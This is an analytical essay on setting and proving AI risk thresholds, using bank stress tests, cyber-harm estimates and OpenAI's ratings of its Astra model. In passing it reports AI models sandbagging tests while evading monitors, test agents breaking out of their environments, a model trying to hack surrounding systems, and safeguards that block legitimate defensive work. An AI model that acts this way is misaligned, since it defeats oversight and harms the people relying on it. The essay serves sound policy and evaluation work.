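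*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. The Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models, and will average each bank's results over two years. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that averaging starts in 2028 and that the Fed expects the changes to halve the year-to-year swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

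If the invented bank's ratio had fallen by 2.0 points in the previous year's test and 3.2 in this one, the average would be 2.6. With the same dividends, its buffer would be 3.0 points instead of 3.6. Averaging is useful if the results differed because of the models or the scenario. But if the bank has taken on more risk, its requirement reflects only half of the increase in the first year.

Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, takes a more radical view. 鲍 reports that he thinks the Fed should stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would then gain less by gaming the test, and the Fed could vary it freely. But the Fed would need another way to set capital requirements, which might well be less clear than a formula.

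### What AI evaluators can copy

The easiest practice to copy is publishing the path as well as the final result. In a hacking test, the path is the number of runs completed at each token budget. Two AI models might each complete a simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs within 100 million tokens, but if one model's three successful runs each took at most 10 million, that model would be much cheaper to use for an attack.

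Evaluators can also present the test scenario as a choice. The Fed stresses that its recessions are not forecasts. An AI report could state that the evaluators chose to give the model network access and leave out active defenders, and explain why. When evaluators change their method, they can test the same AI model with both the old and new methods. The Fed made a similar comparison in December 2025, when it published the banks' combined path in the 2025 test under both its old and proposed models (Federal Reserve, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As*, 2025). Because the banks and the recession were the same, readers could see what the new models changed.

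The buffer formula is much harder for AI companies to copy. Capital is legally defined and audited, and supervisors have decades of data on how loans perform in recessions. The Fed can also subtract losses from capital because both are sums of money, whereas a 30% completion rate and an AI company's safeguards have no common unit.

Disclosure also carries a more direct risk in AI than in banking. A bank has to change what it owns to game a known stress test, but a developer that knew the exact tasks in a dangerous-capability test could train its model to fail them while leaving the underlying ability almost untouched. Evaluators can limit this by publishing the test conditions, the scoring rules and a few sample tasks, and keeping the rest secret from the developer. That only works if someone other than the developer runs the test, as the Fed does for banks.

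## How to choose and justify a threshold for AI

AI has no equivalent of the Federal Reserve's capital formula, so whoever sets an AI threshold has to argue for it. None of the six common kinds of argument is sufficient on its own.

### Six kinds of argument

The most direct basis for a threshold is expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. It lets a company compare dangers as different as everyday fraud and a rare disaster. But a certain loss of $1 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion have the same expected harm, and many people would reasonably fear the second more. A regulator can allow for this by setting separate limits for different sizes of harm, such as a yearly chance of at most 1 in 100 for $1 billion in damage and 1 in a million for $1 trillion. The estimates may also be missing. When Anterola and colleagues applied the method to biological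 weapons, they could not produce a threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened, so nobody can check an estimate of their frequency or success rate against real cases.

A cost-benefit argument counts what people gain from a model, which expected harm leaves out. Suppose a model would do $3 billion of harm a year and $10 billion of good, and safeguards costing $500 million would prevent $2 billion of the harm. On these figures, the company should release the model with the safeguards. A weakness of this argument is that the people who benefit may not be the ones harmed. A company also has an incentive to overestimate its own product's benefits.

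Aviation and nuclear power have limits that an AI regulator could borrow. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the UK nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A company that borrows such a number is harder to accuse of inventing a convenient one. But these limits are hard to transfer to AI because of the units they use. A yearly risk of one in a million is tiny for somebody living near a power station, but a model that exposed eight billion people to it would cause 8,000 expected deaths a year. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. If a company applied it per conversation, a model with a billion conversations a day could cause a catastrophe every day and still comply.

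Where data are missing, regulators can ask experts for estimates, ideally through a structured procedure in which panel members estimate separately, compare their reasons and revise. Expert judgment is the main source of estimates for biological weapons. Experts know more about how an attack might work, but they have no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable in exchange for a given benefit.

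Public deliberation is better suited to choosing a threshold. Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that what companies present as objective risk results from human choices about what to name, measure and address. A broader group may name harms that a company's security staff overlook. But deliberation is slow, and many participants will lack the technical knowledge to judge a risk estimate.

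A threshold can also be justified without estimating harm, by placing it at a visible break in capability, such as the first time a model completes a test attack that every earlier model failed. Such a break is harder to dispute than a line at 5% or 20% because anyone can see it. But the ability may have become dangerous well before any model completed the whole test, or may still be harmless outside it.

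The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed did not clearly favour any one way of setting risk thresholds. On a scale from −2 to 2, they mildly supported basing thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral (−0.02) about inferring acceptable risk from everyday behaviour such as driving. They agreed much more strongly that thresholds need some justification (1.42). It is sensible for experts to estimate the harm and for people with a public mandate to decide how much of it to accept.

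### Risk thresholds first, capability thresholds second

Koessler and colleagues propose a procedure that would keep those two jobs apart:

1. Set risk thresholds, which state how much harm, at what probability, would be too much.
2. Use them to derive capability thresholds. Risk modellers trace how an ability could lead to harm, find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and work out which safeguards would bring it back down.
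3. Decide about development and release mainly by the capability thresholds.

For example, a government might decide that no AI model may raise the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by more than 1 percentage point. Modellers might then estimate that a model able to take over a well-defended company network would raise that chance by 3 points if anyone could use the model, and by 0.5 points if only vetted customers could. The ability to take over such a network becomes the capability threshold, and vetting becomes the required safeguard. Evaluators then only have to test for that ability. If new evidence shows that weaker models are just as dangerous, the company lowers the capability threshold, but the government's 1-point limit does not change.

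Koessler and colleagues recommend this indirect route because abilities are easier to test than risks, which is also the reason the Frontier Model Forum gives. Setting the risk threshold first also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after learning how large it is. A common limit helps a company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to determine which safety measures are adequate.

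The indirect route still depends on an unreliable estimate in its second step, and an error there can go unnoticed in a capability threshold for years. However, modellers can make the estimate when no particular model is due for release and the company has less to gain from a low figure. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a risk threshold gives companies an incentive to underestimate risk. They want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds and release decisions without mechanically determining either, at least until the estimates improve.

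A regulator or company must also justify choosing 1 percentage point. Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs it must settle first: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty about all of these. Better modelling can inform these decisions, but the regulator or company still has to make them.

Experts gave the proposal only moderate support. In the survey, which Schuett also worked on, using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds received an average rating of 0.56, while using them to inform release decisions directly received 1.22. Private-sector respondents gave the statement that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds an average rating of −0.08, compared with 0.70 among everyone else.

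### A calculation for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues tried something close to the second step for hacking. They wanted a common minimum threshold for all companies, which any company could tighten. They applied their formula for expected harm (attacks per year × probability of success × harm per success) to the extra attacks that AI would make possible.

They divide cybercrime into ten types, from phishing to national-scale sabotage. The largest entry is account takeover by phishing. They start from 80 million attempts a year and assume that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add 20%, or 16 million. They assume that 12% of these succeed and that each success costs $10,000:

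16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

The ten types add up to $67.9 billion of extra harm a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this total with a benchmark of $1 billion, the figure in California's definition of a catastrophe. To meet that benchmark, a company would have to cut dangerous users' exposure to the model to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of what it would be with public access.

The total is proportional to the estimate of existing cybercrime damage, and recalculating the target at both ends of that estimate's 90% interval gives a wide range:

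| Existing damage per year | Extra harm with public access | Exposure allowed by a $1 billion benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.74% |

Public access exceeds the benchmark in every row, and this is the conclusion Anterola and colleagues defend most firmly. The target for safeguards is much less certain, because changing just one input can shift it tenfold. It also depends on the benchmark, since a government willing to accept $10 billion a year could allow 15% exposure in the middle row.

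Most of the other inputs are assumptions:

| Input | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's completions of the simulated attack | 6 of 10 | Measured |
| Existing cybercrime damage | $500 billion a year | Estimated from surveys and security spending |
| Division of that damage among ten types of attack | $12 billion to $100 billion each | Assumed, and adjusted to add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attacks because of AI | 2% to 20%, depending on type | Assumed |
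| Success rate of extra attacks on large companies | 60% | Assumed to equal the simulated completion rate |
| Success rate of other extra attacks | 0.1% to 30% | Assumed |
| Exposure when only vetted customers have access | 0.1% to 9% of public access | Assumed |
| Benefit to defenders | None | Assumed |
| Benchmark | $1 billion a year | Chosen |

The only test result in the table accounts for $18 billion of the $67.9 billion. If Mythos Preview had failed all ten runs, the total would still have been $49.9 billion, about fifty times the benchmark, because the help assumed for phishing, fraud and other common crimes does not depend on the simulation result. Across the 95% interval for the 6-in-10 success rate, the total ranges only from about $58 billion to $76 billion. A company therefore cannot use this calculation to work out which score on the simulated attack should count as dangerous.

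Anterola and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses. They also estimated the success rate for attacks on large companies by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, which gave 8.4% instead of 60%. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about $52 billion. Counting AI's help to defenders could lower the total more. If that help offset three quarters of the extra harm from common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, which is still far above the benchmark.

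The verdict on vetted access depends on assumed exposure figures that no measurements support. With those figures, a model available only to vetted customers would cause $0.32 billion of extra harm a year, which is below the $1 billion benchmark. If actual exposure were slightly more than three times as high, the model would exceed the benchmark. Anterola and colleagues suggest treating the figures as targets for an audit of how often false identities get through and how often users defeat the safeguards.

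### An annual total and a single-incident limit

The benchmark also comes from a law that uses a different unit. California's $1 billion refers to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total, mostly from crimes that cost thousands of dollars each. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

Their inputs allow a rough comparison with the legal definition. Only two of the ten types of attack cost more than $1 billion each on average: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and national-scale compromise, at $10 billion. The assumed number of extra successes is 0.0024 a year for the first and 0.00024 for the second, or about one incident every 380 years in total. Attacks through software suppliers cost $500 million on average, and the model would add roughly one every three years. Some of those could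 exceed $1 billion, which would make legal catastrophes more frequent than one in 380 years, but the averages alone are not enough to estimate how much more frequent.

A yearly total of $67.9 billion may well be intolerable. But a report that uses this kind of calculation should justify a yearly limit directly, because a legal limit for single disasters implies nothing about how much ordinary fraud a society should accept.

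### When one success is enough

Anterola and colleagues justify their proposed trigger by a visible break in the results rather than by the dollar figures. No model released before 2026 had completed the whole simulated attack, and then GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both did. Under their rule, a company must strengthen its safeguards when the lower end of the exact confidence interval for a model's completion rate is above zero, with 100 million tokens per run and a fixed test setup.

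Requiring the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for a model's success rate to be above zero is no stricter than requiring at least one success. A model with a true success rate of zero could never succeed, so one success rules out zero, however many runs fail. The lower end is 0.25% for 1 success in 10 runs and 0.05% for 1 in 50.

The chance that a model with true completion rate p triggers the rule in n runs is

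1 − (1 − p)^n

| True completion rate | 10 runs | 50 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Under an "above zero" rule, a model with a true rate of 5% would probably not trigger the rule in a ten-run test but very likely would in a fifty-run test. Anterola and colleagues prefer this rule partly because a specific rate such as 5% would need defending, but choosing the number of runs also effectively sets a rate. A model has an even chance of triggering the rule at a true rate of about 6.7% with ten runs and about 1.4% with fifty.

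They do require evaluators to fix the number of runs beforehand, which prevents a company from stopping while its model is still failing. But they don't propose a number, and a company that wants to stay below the threshold has a reason to register a small one. Whoever adopts this rule should set the number of runs for everyone and explain it as a policy choice, with a table like the one above.

The trigger is the lowest of several that Anterola and colleagues have in mind. Higher ones would cover models that find and exploit real software flaws on their own, and models that break into well-defended networks. These higher triggers matter more now that the newest models can compromise AISI's hardest simulated network in every run, but so far only the lowest has a precise rule.

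### A break in the speed of progress

For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues look for a break in a trend. The danger is that progress becomes too fast for safety work and defences to keep pace, and nobody has a credible way to estimate that danger in dollars, so they start from thresholds that companies have already written. Anthropic's is roughly a doubling of the rate of progress over a year, and OpenAI's is progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months.

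If "several" means three months, both thresholds represent the same amount of extra progress. Doubling the rate for a year adds 12 months of progress, and so does a fivefold rate for three months, since (5 − 1) × 3 = 12. Anterola and colleagues propose the fivefold version as a minimum for all companies because it takes a more capable model to trigger it. They measure progress with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, and compare it with a fixed past period so that steady acceleration doesn't raise the baseline.

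The rule was tested on Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. The model scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 about 134 days earlier, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. That is about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, which was not enough to cross the rule's threshold. The result is less reassuring under Anthropic's standard, because the pace had already more than doubled. Whether it met that standard would depend on whether the pace would last a year and whether AI was the cause. Anthropic determined in November 2026 that its own threshold had been met.

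The fivefold rule is justified on the unusual ground that the leading companies have already implicitly accepted it. Their acceptance makes the rule easier to adopt, but it doesn't show that danger begins at five times the old pace rather than three. The rule also reacts slowly, because it measures how fast a company improved before its newest model was available to help with research.

### Who should choose

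Schuett and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of what specialists think. They sent most of their invitations to an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, and about 127 answered the questions about who should set thresholds. These experts rejected control by companies alone. They also rejected having companies set thresholds now and governments take over later (−1.03). They were neutral (−0.03) about governments setting outer limits and companies choosing thresholds within them.

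The surveyed experts wanted a wide range of people to have a say, including academics (1.43), civil society organisations (1.28), companies (1.12) and the people most affected (1.04). The general public came last, at 0.66. Some respondents worried that the public lacks technical knowledge, but experts are also likely to favour other experts. The survey had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, so its results may overstate support for them.

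*Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". It lists ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety, beginning with the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee also points out that AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

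The committee is right about who should have the authority to set a threshold, because voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk on their behalf but have no such power over a company. Koessler and colleagues also regard regulators as the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds. But a government that has the authority to choose a number won't necessarily choose one. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four principles when the committee's chair questioned him on 30 November. They are human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good, and none of them sets an acceptable level of risk.

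*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, is more specific about the process. It would have federal agencies define AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each, as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. The agencies would have to test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Six months is quick for a government, but companies might release several new models in that time.

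This delay is the best argument for letting companies set thresholds for now. They see a model's abilities before anyone else, and they can revise a threshold in weeks. Even a flawed threshold can make a company act. In April 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity under its framework, which led it to add safeguards and start an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated attack but triggered no such commitment, because Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

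The experts' dislike of the transitional arrangement suggests that a company's good intentions are not enough when it sets a temporary threshold. Competitors may push one another towards lenient thresholds, and a temporary threshold can easily become permanent. A company can reduce the second danger by publishing the risk threshold behind each capability threshold and the estimates that connect them. A government that later wanted to accept less risk could then lower the risk threshold and reuse the company's estimates.

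## How much evidence is enough to say a threshold has been crossed

Even with a fixed threshold, someone has to decide how sure evaluators must be that a model has crossed it. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that can take over a well-defended company network in at least 20% of attempts. After some tests, the evaluators think there is a 5% chance that a new model meets this threshold. Whether 5% is enough to require the safeguards depends on the standard of proof, which is as much a policy choice as the 20% threshold. AI companies explain their standard of proof even less often than their thresholds.

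### The cost of being wrong

A company can make two mistakes here. In a false alarm, it adds safeguards to a model that has not crossed the threshold. In a miss, it leaves them off a model that has. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the company adds the safeguards, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − p) × F. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × M. Adding them is therefore better when

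p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the model really had crossed the threshold. A false alarm wastes $100 million. Missing a real crossing costs $9.9 billion (the harm minus the money saved on safeguards), or 99 times as much as a false alarm. The company should therefore act as if the model has crossed once the probability exceeds 1%, even though at that level 99 alarms in 100 will be false.

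| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| A third as much | 75% |
| The same | 50% |
| 9 times as much | 10% |
| 99 times as much | 1% |
| 999 times as much | 0.1% |

Only the ratio matters, so a company can use the rule without putting a dollar figure on a disaster, but it must decide whose losses to count. The company bears the losses from delays and departing customers, while most of the harm from a miss falls on other people. If it would bear only about a tenth of that harm, the ratio falls from 99 to 9, and a self-interested company would wait until the probability reached 10%. This is a good reason for a regulator that sets a threshold to set the standard of proof too.

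False alarms also hurt outsiders. OpenAI warned in September 2026 that the extra checks on its Astra model could stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would keep some agencies and businesses from fixing security weaknesses while AI-assisted attacks were increasing. Needless restrictions on a hacking model can therefore leave some networks easier to attack, and an honest estimate of F has to include that harm.

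The calculation assumes that the safeguards work. If they would prevent only half of the $10 billion in harm, they are worse value, and the company should add them at a probability of 2% instead of 1%. Weaker safeguards therefore require stronger evidence, which seems perverse, but the company also has other options, such as not releasing the model. A false alarm costs a different amount under each option, so each requires a different standard of proof. A two-week pause for more testing costs much less than cancelling a product, so much weaker evidence can justify it.

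### "No evidence" and "cannot rule out"

Suppose the evaluators run the model ten times against the well-defended network and it fails every time. They could write either of these sentences:

- "We found no evidence that the model has crossed the 20% threshold."
- "We cannot rule out that the model has crossed the 20% threshold."

Suppose the threshold is a 20% success rate and a model fails all ten test runs. This result doesn't show that the model has crossed the threshold, but it doesn't rule that out either. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, which is above the customary 5% cut-off. A company that waits for proof of danger will release the model, while one that waits for proof of safety will add safeguards. Under the 5% convention, the second company would need 14 straight failures to clear the model.

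The choice between these rules also affects how well companies test. If a company may release a model whenever it finds no evidence of danger, it benefits from running few tests with small budgets. If it must rule the danger out, poor tests count against it, so it has a reason to pay for better ones, as a chemical manufacturer does when the legal limit depends on a cautious bound. The stricter rule needs a stated cut-off, though, because no number of tests that find no danger can exclude it entirely. Without a cut-off, a company could say it "cannot rule out" danger for any model, or stop saying so when that became inconvenient.

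Neither sentence gives the probability that the error-cost rule needs. To calculate it, the evaluators have to start from an estimate they made before the test. Suppose they thought there was a 20% chance that the model had crossed. Assume for simplicity that models past the threshold succeed in exactly 20% of attempts and all others never do. After ten failures, the probability is

(0.2 × 0.107) ÷ (0.2 × 0.107 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2.6%

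At a 2.6% probability that the model has crossed the threshold, a company should add the safeguards if missing a crossing would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it would be 9 times as bad.

The figure also assumes that the model was trying to succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors noticing, in experiments that pushed it to evade those monitors. If the evaluators thought that 30% of models past the threshold would hide their ability, ten failures would leave an 8.6% probability that the model is past the threshold. They would have to defend both the 20% and the 30% as judgements, since the ten runs determine neither.

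### Can evaluators leave the values to others?

The rule seems to let evaluators estimate the probability while policymakers judge how serious each kind of error would be. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can estimate the probability without also making that judgment.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists have to make value judgements because their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

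Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses and can just report how probable they are. A batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, and wrongly declaring it free of live virus would be much worse for the children, so no single standard of evidence could suit both uses. If a scientist reports a 99% probability that the batch has no live virus, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether that is high enough.

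Rudner had anticipated this answer and objected that "the probability is 99%" is itself a hypothesis that the scientist has to accept. Jeffrey thought that being 99% confident of something was different from accepting a statement about one's confidence. His distinction is plausible for a person's private beliefs but less convincing for an institute that publishes a figure like 2.6%, because somebody there has to decide that the calculation is good enough to publish.

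Heather Douglas's more damaging objection, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), is that the judgements enter before anyone has a probability to report. Her main example is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Between 1978 and 1990, pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The last review, which the paper industry sponsored, found the fewest. Some slides were borderline, and pathologists could exaggerate the danger by counting them as cancer or understate it by leaving them out. Their choices are already in the data when a statistician calculates the probability, so reporting it to more decimal places won't remove them.

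The Astra system card contains a similar case. One of its biology tests has 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and the model refused to answer many of them. Astra scored 63% if refusals count as wrong answers and 90% if they count as right. OpenAI had chosen 80% as its indicative threshold. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out when it scores its own tests, which would give about 86% here.

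OpenAI counted the refusals as correct because it wanted a cautious upper bound, and it published both scores. On that basis, Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for High biological capability. If OpenAI had counted the refusals as wrong, Astra would have exceeded them on two.

Hacking tests involve the same kind of decision. In one task on a benchmark called ExploitBench, Astra failed to exploit the software flaw it was assigned, then got in through a different flaw it remembered. ExploitBench gives full credit for getting in. ExploitGym, another benchmark in the card, gives credit only if the model used the intended flaw. ExploitBench's rule is closer to what a victim would care about, while ExploitGym's is better for testing whether a model can work from unfamiliar material.

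Gregor Betz defended the older ideal in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), arguing that scientists can hedge a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. For example, "Astra scored between 63% and 90%, depending on how one counts refusals" is true under either counting method, and the decision-maker can choose between them. The IPCC takes the same approach when it reports ranges and confidence levels.

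Hedging works well for refusals because the two extremes are obvious, but less well when nobody can list the alternatives, such as all the prompts and tools the evaluators might have tried. The safest hedge would be that the model's ability lies somewhere between its score and perfection, which is no use to a regulator. Evaluators have to stop hedging at some point, and the right point depends partly on how much harm an error would do. That harm matters for the claims people use to decide whether a threshold has been crossed, though Betz is right that it doesn't matter for a statement such as "the model failed ten times", which is certain enough for any purpose.

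Separating measurements from thresholds can therefore mean making the value judgements in a measurement traceable, since they can't be removed. The evaluators state each choice that could change the verdict, explain which mistake they were trying to avoid, and give the result under the main alternative. A reader who would have counted refusals differently can then redo the comparison. Thresholds still leave more room for choice than measurements do. Different ways of counting refusals can move Astra's score between 63% and 90% but not to 30%, whereas OpenAI could have put the indicative threshold anywhere.

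### Astra, from August to December

OpenAI's decisions about Astra's hacking ability involved all of these choices. The company made those decisions in public over four months, and the evidence got stronger at each step.

| Date in 2026 | What was measured | What was judged |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Strong early results on internal coding and hacking tests, without published scores | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
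| 1 September | Benchmark scores, and working attacks on a browser and an operating system | OpenAI believed that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient |
| 1 December | Success in every completed run on AISI's hardest simulated network | AISI said the results supported the Critical rating |

OpenAI based its conclusion in its August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on a few days of preliminary tests and on expert assessments. It quoted its definition of Critical but gave no probability that Astra met it, so outsiders could not tell whether it thought the chance was 5% or 60%. It nevertheless paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and said it would involve government agencies and safety organisations in testing. Axios reported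 in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI who described this as "erring on the side of caution". The caution was justified, because a false alarm would only hold up some work for a few weeks, while a miss could have done damage before any release. OpenAI's test agents had recently broken out of their test environments and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that a model can cause harm while its developer is still evaluating it.

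By 1 September, OpenAI had much better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the company suspected that some of the flaws in the test had appeared in the model's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, on which Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to give the model any ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the official version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system succeeded within 12 hours.

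OpenAI still had to judge whether this matched its definition. It summarised its finding as an ability to exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems", and the two expert-led attacks alone would hardly count as many. OpenAI also published less clear-cut results from independent tests by the security company Irregular. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, says that success on challenges rated Hard rose from 17% to 39%, while neither model solved any rated Elite, the top category.

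When missing a crossed threshold is much worse than raising a false alarm, OpenAI had more than enough evidence to rate Astra above High. A company that wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt could have cited Irregular's findings to keep Astra at High, but that would have been a mistake. Irregular's tests included only seven Elite challenges and had no public internet access, whereas OpenAI's experts let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents. A well-funded attacker might be able to reproduce those easier conditions, so Astra's failure in Irregular's tests doesn't cancel its success with OpenAI's experts.

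The second judgement in September, that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, needed a much higher standard of proof, because a mistake would mean releasing a dangerous model. If that is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the company should release the model only when it is at least 99% sure that the safeguards are adequate. By the same ratio, the company needs very little evidence to call a model dangerous.

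OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. Astra did not refuse the remaining 8.5% of the hacking requests. Other filters and monitors back up its refusals, but OpenAI did not say how likely the whole system was to block such requests, or how likely it had to be. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

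The December results came from outside OpenAI. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, this time without planting a route for attackers to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards disabled, took over the network in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with a twelfth run cut short by a technical fault, and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds that AISI tested a pre-release version of the newer model from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI had therefore already rated that model Critical by the time AISI published.

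Chance is no longer much of an issue with 12 successes in 12 runs, since the exact 95% interval for the success rate has a lower end of 74%. The remaining uncertainty is about what the successes represent. Thesis9 reports that AISI's results bear on one of OpenAI's two criteria for Critical, which is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's September summary described the other, which is exploiting unknown flaws in many systems. AISI's tests therefore support the same rating on different grounds, which is more informative than a repeat of OpenAI's tests.

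Two parts of the criterion about new attacks required judgement. The network followed many standard security practices, but it was smaller than most corporate networks and had no active defenders, so it may not count as "hardened". The definition also requires an "end-to-end" attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI says they effectively began as intruders already inside the network, so a strict reader could object that the first stage of the attack was missing. AISI plans to test outside and inside starts separately, which could answer this objection, while more runs on the same network would not. Until those tests are done, it is accurate to say that the results "support" the rating.

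### Precaution in biology

For biological weapons, OpenAI applied two standards of proof to Astra in the same document. It treated the model as High "precautionarily" after three of the four tests came out above their indicative thresholds, and said that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. It also concluded that the model did not need to be treated as Critical, because none of four other tests had come out above its threshold.

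The second conclusion is a "no evidence" finding, and the thresholds behind it are tentative. OpenAI called three of them difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. On the fourth test, predicting how well altered viral shells will work, Astra scored 0.528 against a preliminary threshold of 0.600. In August, OpenAI had asked whether it could rule out Critical hacking ability. Scores below four provisional thresholds don't rule out Critical ability in biology, though OpenAI may well be right that the model lacks it.

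OpenAI reached the same two biology ratings for GPT-6.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that the new models deserved a Critical rating in biology but was "not so confident that they don't". He would have worried more if they had not already been Critical in cybersecurity. The error-cost rule partly supports this reasoning, because a missed crossing does less harm when strong protections are already in place. Tight security around the model's weights would help against both dangers, but training a model to refuse hacking requests does nothing to stop someone who wants help with a pathogen.

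Anthropic had faced a similar decision in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 could significantly help people make known chemical or biological weapons, but it released the model with the stronger safeguards meant for models that could.

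Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) reports, among other evidence, a small trial in which people drafted plans for a biological weapons project. Participants with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. The company had estimated beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times would add significant risk. The result was within the acceptable range, but the groups were small and the score was close to the 2.8 limit, so Anthropic decided that it could not rule out the danger. A company that required positive evidence of a crossing would have cleared the model on the same trial. The precaution was also a fairly small burden, because the new filters targeted a narrow set of weapons-related requests and most users would never notice them.

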